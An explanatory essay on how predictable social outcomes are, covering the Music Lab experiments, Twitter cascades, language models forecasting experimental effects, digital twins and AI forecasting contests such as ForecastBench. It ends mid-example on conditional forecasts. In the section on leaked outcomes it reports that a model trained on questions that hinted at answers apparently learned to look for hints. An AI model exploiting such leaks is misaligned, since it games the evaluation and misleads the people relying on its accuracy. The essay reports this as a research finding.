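When people influence each other, a crowd can be hard to predict even for someone who knows everyone's tastes. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. They may have judged it badly, or its success may have depended partly on luck. To find out, someone would have to rerun history several times.

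For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts created a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw no information about other people's choices. It divided the rest equally among eight "worlds". Visitors to a world saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, but nothing about the other worlds. Every song started with zero downloads.

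They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. In the first experiment, every visitor saw the songs in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top.

Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that when a site listed songs in random order, a visitor had about a 20% chance of listening to the current favourite and a 7% chance of listening to a song of average popularity. When the site ranked them by popularity, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

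Visible download counts made success more unequal. Salganik and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song has them all. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. In the second experiment's independent group, it was 0.19.

Success also became less predictable. A song's unpredictability is the difference in its market share between two worlds, averaged across all pairs of worlds. If a song had 1%, 3% and 8% of the downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 2, 5 and 7 points, averaging 4.7. Some difference arises by chance even without social influence, so Salganik and colleagues randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and compared the halves. In both experiments, the worlds differed significantly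 more than the halves did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

The same songs ended in different places because songs that were lucky early attracted more listeners. In the second experiment, about 40% of listens led to a download. Suppose two songs are equally appealing, but a few early visitors happen to put one at the top while the other stays in the middle. Of the next 100 visitors, about 50 will listen to the top song and 20 will download it. Only about five will listen to the other, and two will download it. The gap widens, which gives later visitors even more reason to think the leader is better.

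A song's appeal still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured appeal by popularity in the independent group, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs' average ranks across the worlds had a correlation of 0.93 between the two experiments. A forecaster could therefore predict a song's average success over many histories quite well, but a record company needs to predict its success in just one.

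Salganik and Watts report a third experiment with 2,930 people who were mostly older and more international. Inequality in the two worlds was similar to that in the second experiment, but the songs' average ranks correlated with the earlier ones at only 0.52. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half of six of the eight worlds with the younger audience but came fifth and sixth with the older one. Unpredictability seemed lower, perhaps because these people listened to twice as many songs and so were less likely to overlook a good one.

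Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or participants could not eliminate this unpredictability. Their conclusion applies to a forecaster who knows the songs and what sort of people will visit. A forecaster who also knew exactly who would arrive, in what order and how each would respond could in principle predict the result, but nobody has that information in advance.

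Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where critics, advertising and friends all play a part, which would make success even harder to predict. But a forecaster in a real market may know how much a company plans to spend on advertising. Music Lab's visitors risked no money and acted only for themselves, so its results don't directly apply to investors or company boards.

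Whoever controls the ranking can influence which songs become popular. In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers inverted the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A platform that both predicts hits and ranks them could therefore help make its predictions come true.

### How far a post will spread

Researchers can't rerun a real social network's history, so they have to estimate the limit on its predictability indirectly. Martin and colleagues tried to predict how often Twitter users would repost a link, using only information available before the first post. Their data covered 852 million posts by 51 million users in February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week.

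Information about the content, such as its topic and source website, gave an R² close to zero, and it stayed below 0.05 even when the model included how often people had reposted the same link before. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave an R² of nearly 0.2. Adding the user's past success raised this to 0.42, and to 0.48 for the 183 million posts with complete data. Past success alone predicted almost as well as all the information combined.

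Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining variance is random. This is plausible, but their model used a post's general topic and very little else about its content. A current language model given the full text might find useful patterns that the broad topics don't capture.

They also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million users. A post's quality was the average number of new people each recipient passed it on to. They ran the process 1,000 times for each combination of starting user and quality, for a total of 8 billion runs. The variation between runs with the same starting user and quality shows how much error would remain for a forecaster who knew everything except the chance events in each run.

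If all posts had the same quality, set to match the average spread on Twitter, this forecaster could reach an R² of 0.93. If quality averaged 0.2 and typically varied by 0.03 from post to post, the maximum R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's quality exactly. This is probably because variation produces more high-quality posts, which can spread very widely but by very different amounts from run to run.

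The ceiling also falls when the forecaster misjudges quality. For posts with a true quality of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in the forecaster's estimate rose from 0.06 to 0.09. Few companies could estimate the appeal of a new product that precisely.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit is not far from what their model achieved. This conclusion depends on how closely their simulation resembles Twitter and on how much real posts vary in quality, which they could not observe directly. R² is also sensitive to a few hugely successful posts, so a forecaster with a low R² might still be good at telling which of two ordinary posts will spread further.

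Forecasts usually improve greatly once a post has started to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) studies whether a post that has already reached a certain number of people will reach twice as many. Martin and colleagues call forecasting from early results "peeking" and compare it to predicting a film's total takings from its opening weekend. Peeking is useful to a company that can launch many products cheaply and then promote the ones that sell, but it doesn't help a film studio decide which script to buy.

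## Predicting the effects of an action before it is taken

A film studio choosing a script and a grocery chain deciding whether to raise its prices have no early results to look at, so they need to forecast the difference their action will make. Researchers can check such forecasts against randomised experiments, which measure that difference on average. They ask a forecaster to predict an experiment's result without seeing it, then compare the prediction with the actual result.

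### Simulated survey participants

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In experiments like these, some participants read a message or watch a short video, others don't, and everyone then answers the same questions. The paper appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, but its main results concern GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

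According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper *taz*, GPT-4 received each study's design and answer scales, along with profiles of invented participants listing their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. It answered as each of these people would, and the researchers estimated each effect by comparing the answers across conditions. If the simulated participants rated a policy at 58 out of 100 after reading a message and at 54 without it, the predicted effect was 4 points.

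*Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured effects for an earlier version of the study. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalysed the released predictions and found a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that its predictions and human ones were more accurate combined than either were alone.

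GPT-4's training data might have included the results of some of these experiments, and the model could have reproduced them instead of predicting them. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted online before the training data ended, and the correlations stayed high. GPT-4's predictions may still draw on older experiments with similar messages, but that is a legitimate way to forecast, and human experts do it too.

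The model was less accurate about the size of effects. Both taz and Bickley report that its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters also overestimated the effects.

### Right order, wrong size

Suppose the grocery chain has two versions of a letter explaining its price rise and wants to know how much each would increase the share of customers who stay. A model predicts an increase of 4 percentage points for the first letter and 2 for the second. The true effects are 2 points and 1 point. The model has ranked the letters correctly, and if it doubled every effect in this way, its predictions for any number of letters would correlate perfectly with the true effects.

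Now suppose the chain has 100,000 customers, each worth $30 to it if they stay, and sending either letter costs $90,000. A letter must keep 3,000 customers, or 3 points, to pay for itself. The forecast for the first letter is 4 points, so the chain sends it. The chain keeps only 2,000 customers, worth $60,000, and so loses $30,000.

Doubling every effect is exactly as inaccurate as ignoring the action altogether. If the true effect is b and the model predicts 2b, its error is b, and a forecaster who always predicts no effect is also wrong by b. Shao and colleagues compare the two with a score called skill:

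skill = 1 − (model's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of always predicting zero).

A model that always predicted twice the actual effect would have a skill of 0. GPT-4's skill was only 0.10, although its correlation was 0.81. When Shao and colleagues rescaled its predictions for each experiment, using a factor estimated only from the other experiments, its skill rose to 0.66. Most of GPT-4's error therefore came from exaggerating the effects, which someone with enough results from past experiments can correct.

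They also counted how often GPT-4 came within 0.2 standard deviations of the human result, even after allowing for sampling error. A standard deviation is the typical distance of people's answers from the average. GPT-4's unscaled predictions passed this test in 58 of the 156 comparisons, while always predicting zero passed in 72, because many of the real effects were tiny. But GPT-4 also passed in 16 comparisons where the zero forecast failed. A simulation that ignored the message would have passed only one or two of these by luck, so GPT-4's predictions did reflect some of the message's real effect.

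A correction estimated in one setting may not work in another. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares ten models and finds that they reproduce the direction of effects more reliably than the size. The configuration that matched effect sizes best, which used the small model GPT-5 Nano, overstated some published effects and understated others, so halving all its predictions would have improved some and made the rest worse.

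Forecasts that are right on average can also mislead a chain that acts on the highest one. Suppose it considers 50 letters, each of which would really keep 1% of its customers, and the forecasts miss by about 1 percentage point in either direction at random. The highest forecast will average about 3.25%. About two times in three it will exceed 3%, and the chain will send a letter that loses money. The highest of many forecasts is likely to be too high, so the chain should expect a smaller effect than the forecast, or test the letter in a few stores first.

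### Human experts and field experiments

Human forecasts provide a baseline for judging the models. In a 2018 study, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how hard people would work at a dull computer task under 15 financial and psychological incentives. The experts' average forecast correlated with the results at 0.77. It was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, because individual errors partly cancelled out. Senior and highly cited academics were no more accurate than the others, and people without academic expertise ranked the incentives about as well as the experts did.

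Matching a group's average forecast is therefore a higher standard than matching one expert. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) applied this standard to a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The pooled forecasts of 119 experts correlated with the measured effects at 0.87, GPT-4's forecasts at 0.89, and the older GPT-3.5's at 0.07. This was a single experiment, so the small gap between GPT-4 and the experts is weak evidence that GPT-4 predicts better.

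Experts have done worse at forecasting what people will do in daily life. In 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported on a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many interventions at once on the same outcome. They tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise, designed by teams of scientists, on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The most effective one gave people a small reward for returning after a missed workout. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

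Language models predict the results of such studies less accurately too. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested their method on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than in the survey experiments, though the correlations were comparable to those of pooled experts. The newspaper taz describes the loss of accuracy as considerable and notes that the megastudies included field experiments.

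Part of the fall may come from how megastudies work. If V is the variance of the true effects and S is the variance that sampling error adds to the measured ones, even a forecaster who knew every true effect could expect a correlation of only about

√(V / (V + S)).

If the true effects and the sampling error each have a standard deviation of about 1 point, even perfect predictions of the true effects would have an expected correlation of only about √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 with the measured effects. Programmes that all aim to get people to the gym may have similar true effects, which would lower this limit. The 70 survey experiments covered many topics, so their effects probably differed more and were easier to tell apart.

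Models can also overestimate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small, older models to simulate a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. All three models made their largest errors when estimating effects on action. A model with this weakness might correctly predict that a price rise will anger shoppers but wrongly predict that they will leave.

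In *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose between possible conclusions of 319 published field experiments and was right about 78% of the time. It did worse on experiments about gender and on those in non-Western settings. Because the results were already public, some of them may have been in its training data.

### Newer models

Newer models are harder to test because their training data include more published experiments. Vivalt (2026) avoided this problem in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* by using only papers that appeared after each model's training data ended. The models, which had no internet access, read researchers' registered study plans, almost all for randomised trials, and forecast the effects directly instead of simulating participants. For example, they forecast how a set of pricing schemes would change the share of a shop's visitors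 who bought something.

This left 862 questions from 21 papers for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose stated cutoff is 30 April 2026. Vivalt reports mean squared errors for those questions. The typical errors below are the square roots of those figures, in standard deviations of each outcome.

| Forecaster | Typical error | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.19 | 0.13 |
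| GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Astra came much closer to the right effect sizes than GPT-4 had in the survey experiments, where GPT-4's skill was 0.10 before rescaling. The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies differ. The line relating the reported effects to Astra's forecasts had a slope of 0.86. A slope of 1 would mean the forecasts were the right size on average, and a slope of about 0.5 would mean they were twice as large as they should be. Part of Astra's remaining error is sampling error in the trials. On questions where Vivalt could subtract that error, Astra's skill was about 0.62.

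The models' stated uncertainty was also useful. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. Five of the six models' ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, while GPT-5.1's were too narrow and contained it only 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a company could use the width of the range to decide which actions to test before relying on a forecast.

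A training cutoff doesn't rule out leaks, since researchers often present their findings before releasing a paper. Vivalt searched for such early disclosures and asked the models to flag any results they recalled. They flagged none for the papers in the study, though they did for some that the search had already excluded. If leaks explained the models' success, removing the papers they forecast best should have eliminated their advantage. But a model's errors stayed below those of the simple average even after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones it had forecast best.

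The outcomes in the sample may still have been easier to predict than those of a typical business decision. The registered plans described each intervention in detail, and the models tended to do better when the descriptions were longer. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans were matched to a reported result and passed the later checks. Vivalt compares the models with simple rules, not with human experts answering the same questions.

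An error that looks small in standard deviations can also matter a lot to a company. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If 4% of the grocery chain's 100,000 shoppers normally leave, one standard deviation is √(0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.196, or 19.6 percentage points, so the median error is about 1 percentage point. That is about 1,000 shoppers, a quarter of the number who normally leave. A forecast with that error would be accurate enough to reject a disastrous price rise, but not to choose between two similar ones.

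More capable models are not always more accurate when they simulate participants instead of forecasting directly. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports that a smaller model's effect sizes were off by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, while the average errors of three leading general-purpose models ranged from about 1.3 to 3.9. The paper attributes the larger errors to training that makes a model's simulated people too alike. It measures an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of answers within them. If a message moves answers by 2 points and real answers typically vary by 10, the effect is 0.2. If the simulated answers vary by only 2, the same difference becomes an effect of 1. Vivalt largely avoids this problem by asking for effects in their original units and using the spread among real people.

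The same paper introduces Chiron, a language model further trained on human behaviour, like Centaur. Chiron's average error was 0.22 standard deviations. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.87, compared with 0.54 to 0.70 for the other models, and it got the direction right 90.5% of the time.

Newer simulations don't always exaggerate effects. Shao and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate two experiments that told people how widely others shared their concern about climate change. They found no sign of overestimation in their registered tests. On a measure of what participants thought other people believed, the simulated effect was 0.065 standard deviations and the real one was 0.351. Shao and colleagues singled out this measure after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the registered tests. Halving the simulated effect, as GPT-4's record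 suggests doing, would have increased the error.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and answers as that person would. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes the best-known example, in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. Both the twins and the participants answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The twins reproduced the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

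The 85% is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own earlier answers, not the share of answers the twins got right. For example, if people repeat their earlier answer 80% of the time and their twins match that answer 68% of the time, the normalised accuracy is 0.68/0.80 = 85%. The adjustment is reasonable, since a twin can hardly be expected to predict someone's answers better than that person's own later answers do. But a forecaster who knows nothing about individuals can also score high. If 70% of people give the same answer to a question, someone who always guesses that answer scores 0.70/0.80 = 88%. A twin's score is therefore informative only when compared with the score of a simple guess on the same questions.

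Later tests have been less favourable. In *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) describes a study that found digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they represent.

One reason may be that models rely too heavily on what they know about a person. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measures how well a set of personal traits explains the variation in answers to 11 survey questions. The traits explained 9% to 24% of the variation among real people and 41% to 91% among people simulated by GPT-5-mini. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the figures were 9% and 71%. Simulated people with the same traits mostly give the same answer, while real people with the same traits often disagree. Random inconsistency in human answers would explain the gap only if those answers were extremely unreliable.

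### Individuals, groups and effects

A twin can predict individuals poorly and still predict the effect of an action well. Suppose a model misjudges how much each of 10,000 shoppers will spend by about $20, with separate random errors for the old prices and the new ones. Its estimate of the change in one shopper's spending will typically be off by $20 × √2 ≈ $28. Its estimate of the average change across all the shoppers will typically be off by only $28/√10,000, or about 28 cents.

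A second model misjudges each shopper by only $3, but always in the same direction and only under the new prices. It predicts individuals far better than the first model, but its estimate of the average effect is wrong by $3 because the errors don't cancel out.

Li and Ji found something similar in the 62-country climate experiment, where each simulated participant had the profile of a real one. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, about the same as two ordinary regressions using the same background information, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4. The regressions were fitted to human data, so this comparison doesn't test forecasting without evidence, but it does show that a model can produce realistic individual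 answers and still misjudge the effects of an intervention.

Making a model better at predicting individuals' answers could make it worse at predicting effects. When Li and Ji gave the models example answers from similar people, errors about individuals fell, but errors about effects rose in eight of nine cases. In Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of action, the error about effects rose from 8 points to 44. A chain that chose its model by how well it matched past customer surveys could easily pick the wrong one for predicting the effects of a price change.

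Companies often want to know which customers will react most, which requires more detail than predicting an overall average but less than predicting each individual. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects, but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A forecast that a discount will work is therefore probably more reliable than a forecast that it will work mainly on young families. The GPT-4 simulations also often found significant effects where the original studies had found none.

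### What these tests leave out

Participants in these experiments didn't know that anyone was forecasting their answers, and no one used the forecasts to influence them. If the chain used such forecasts every week, some shoppers might learn to wait for discounts or hide their habits. The accuracy figures above therefore don't account for such reactions.

The experiments also leave out rivals and officials. Even with a perfect forecast of how shoppers respond in 20 trial stores, the chain wouldn't know whether its rival would match a national price rise. Vivalt's sample includes two studies of real policies, one on school phone bans and one on limits to buying sugary drinks with food benefits, but both are about how people respond to officials, not how officials respond to a company.

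Most survey experiments measure answers within minutes, but effects often fade. In the gym study, only 8% of the programmes still had a detectable effect after the four weeks ended. Even perfect predictions of the four-week results would have greatly overestimated the lasting effects of most programmes. The effect of a price rise can instead grow over time if few customers leave in the first month but more leave as they notice cheaper shops nearby.

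## Forecasting lives, social trends and political events

Few of these experiments follow people for more than a few weeks. Forecasting contests can cover months or years, because many forecasters answer the same questions and the organisers score the answers once they know the outcomes. Most contests ask for passive forecasts, so they test how well people and AI systems foresee events rather than reactions.

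### Life outcomes

Lundberg and colleagues studied the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict children's school grades at fifteen from survey data up to age nine. The 160 teams also had to predict five other outcomes, including the family's material hardship and whether it had faced eviction. They had data on 4,242 families with children born around 2000 and saw the outcomes for half of them. The organisers scored the teams' predictions for other families, and the results appeared in 2020.

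The best R² was about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is √(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.89 times the error from predicting the average for every family. The best models were only slightly more accurate than a regression on four variables, including the mother's education. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that every team made large errors on the same families.

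To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. Some events that affected the children happened after the survey at age nine, and the survey had never covered some circumstances that mattered. A few thousand families are also a small sample for an algorithm to learn which of nearly 13,000 variables are useful. Better surveys and larger samples could reduce the last two problems, but a survey at age nine cannot record later events.

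PreFer, a later Dutch contest, lets researchers compare two kinds of data. Participants used information up to 2020 to predict which people aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part used a survey panel with detailed questions about attitudes and plans. The other used government registers, which cover the whole population but don't record attitudes. High accuracy in PreFer wouldn't show that other life outcomes are equally predictable, because people often plan to have a child and can report this in a survey, while hardly anyone plans to lose their home.

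### Social trends

The Forecasting Collaborative, which published its results in 2023, asked social scientists to forecast averages for the United States instead of individual lives. The topics included life satisfaction, political polarisation, sentiment on social media, and racial and gender bias. In the first round, 86 teams studied past data and submitted forecasts for each of the 12 months from May 2020. Six months later, 120 teams submitted new or revised forecasts using the latest figures.

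On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as a straight-line trend or a forecast of no change. They were also no more accurate than the pooled forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the topic, combined several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

Averages for a whole country often change little from month to month, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. To beat it, an expert has to know when the average will move and by how much, and theories about why attitudes change often don't specify either. The contest covered only the first year of a pandemic, so experts might do better or worse in an ordinary year.

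### Political events before 2026

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring political experts' forecasts in the 1980s. In a 2005 book, he reported that 284 experts had failed to beat crude extrapolations of past trends. He later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, the contest that identified the superforecasters.

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute launched ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half of the score comes from "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and half from "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In the first results, leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about as accurate as the median forecast of people with little or no forecasting experience, and significantly less accurate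 than the superforecasters' median.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that, as of October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. The Institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

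### Parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, by Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news and pools the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the entries by xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

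Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none, because a small gap is hard to detect in noisy scores. The Institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more forcefully. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The Institute plans to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

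A commenter on an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute complained that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd. Pooling forecasts usually improves accuracy, so a single model that matched this median would probably beat most individual superforecasters. Cassi's system gets some of the same benefit by pooling several models.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. The Institute considers these questions a better test of judgment because they often concern novel events. But entrants receive the market's current price with each question, so they can do well by copying it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked how much entrants add to that price. As of 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than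 the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters would appear to beat the price by luck at the usual 5% threshold.

*AIA Forecaster*, a November 2025 technical report, describes a similar pattern on other questions. Its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was less accurate than the consensus in heavily traded prediction markets. Even so, averages of the system's forecasts and the consensus were more accurate than the consensus alone.

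A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one's forecasts if the two make different mistakes. If a market's probabilities are typically off by 10 percentage points and a model's by 20, and their errors are independent, then weighting the market 0.8 and the model 0.2 gives a typical error of √((0.8 × 10)² + (0.2 × 20)²) ≈ 8.9 points. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested this on 4,974 questions with four open models that couldn't search for news. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, which came mostly from markets and crowds. Combining model forecasts with the existing ones still improved on the existing ones by 3.35%. The gain fell by about half if the models saw the existing forecast first, probably because they then repeated some of its mistakes.

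### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, humans took the first two places and an AI system by the company Preseen came third. The Hindustan Times reports that an AI system won the summer cup on 5 September and that other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters that he had spent less than 150 hours and a few thousand dollars on it. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. The win doesn't show that they were wrong, since events with a 15% chance happen fairly often.

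A ranking like this is weak evidence because it depends heavily on luck. Each cup has about fifty questions. Suppose one forecaster's average Brier score would be 0.01 better than another's in the long run, and the difference on a single question typically varies by 0.15. After fifty questions, chance typically shifts the average difference by 0.15/√50 ≈ 0.021, so the better forecaster leads only about two times in three. It would take around 900 questions to distinguish them reliably. The top-ten list also changed a lot between seasons, with only two humans and two AI systems from the spring list still on it partway through the summer.

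The cup also doesn't match its competitors carefully. Hundreds of people enter, but they aren't necessarily the best human forecasters. The scoring rewards whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which favours a program that can check the news at all hours. Constant checking is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the program reasons better from the same information. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes the results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head competitions.

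A controlled comparison would choose both sides in advance, give them the same questions at the same time and specify how to test the difference. Metaculus did something like this with bots and professional forecasters in four successive quarters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the bots' average scores relative to the professionals, with negative numbers meaning that the professionals did better:

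| Quarter | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The professionals led every time, though their lead in late 2024 could have been chance. These bots were much weaker than the systems of 2026. When Metaculus (2026) launched a new benchmark in February, it said professionals were still ahead and projected that AI models would overtake them in mid-2027. That projection covered general-purpose models, which have usually been several months behind specialised forecasting systems.

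### Leaked outcomes

Researchers often test AI forecasters on past events to avoid waiting for new ones. As with published experiments, the outcomes may be in the system's training data. A search engine can also reveal them, even when the researcher limits the search to older pages, because websites update their articles and later events affect how results are ranked.

A forecasting question written after the event may hint at the answer. If a researcher asks whether a competition authority will fine a grocery chain more than $10 million, a forecaster can guess that the authority opened an inquiry. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write forecasting questions from news articles. They instructed the models not to give away the answers, but over 40% of the selected questions still did so to some extent. They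 had another model rewrite the questions to remove the hints, and searched only a fixed archive for news published at least a month before each outcome. When they trained a model with the hints left in, it became worse at real forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for hints instead.

Leakage doesn't always have a visible effect. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without any news or prices. If the models had remembered outcomes, they should have done much better on events from before their training data ended, but the four Claude models had slightly better Brier scores on later events, at 0.183 to 0.192. Forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes for every question would have scored about 0.216. Knowledge from training alone removed only 11% to 15% of that error, which suggests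 that current systems owe much of their accuracy to searching for news.

ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup avoid leakage by using questions about events that haven't happened yet, so their results are more trustworthy than claims of superhuman accuracy based on past events.

### Longer horizons

The cup's questions cover about four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known outcomes are also mostly short-term. Parity over weeks or months doesn't establish longer-term parity, and AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check it over years.

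Researchers can shorten the wait for answers by using a game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A model reads a report on the first 60 turns and makes forecasts, and the game then plays on until the answers are known. Across nine models, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The models' errors on quantities, such as the number of cities, grew almost fivefold.

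The models also underestimated how badly things could go. For each quantity, they forecast a low value that the outcome should fall below only 10% of the time. At the longest horizons, civilisations' treasuries fell below that value about half the time. A company that used such forecasts to decide how much cash to hold could run out far more often than it expected.

Evidence on how well people forecast several years ahead is limited. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate. With so few questions, the comparison could miss a real difference.

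### "If it happens" and "if we do it"

Even an excellent passive forecast may not help someone choose an action. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether an action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions instead, but conditional forecasts can also mislead.

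Suppose the grocery chain wants to know whether its rival will raise prices if the chain does. Both firms tend to raise prices when wholesale costs rise. The table shows invented data for 1,000 months.

| Wholesale costs | Months | Months in which the chain raises prices | Chance that the rival raises prices if the chain does | Chance if the chain doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 400 | 360 | 80% | 70% |
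| Steady | 600 | 60 | 20% | 10% |

The chain raises prices in 420 months, and the rival also raises prices in 0.8 × 360 + 0.2 × 60 = 300 of them, or 71%. In the other 580 months, the rival raises prices 82 times, or 14%. A price rise by the chain appears to make one by the rival 57 percentage points more likely.

Most of that difference comes from wholesale costs. If the chain raised prices in every month, whatever happened to costs, the rival would do so 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% of the time. If the chain never raised them, the figure would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%. The chain's decision therefore changes the chance by only 10 points. Statisticians write the two kinds of forecast as

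P(rival raises | chain raises) = 71%

P(rival raises | do(chain raises)) = 44%.

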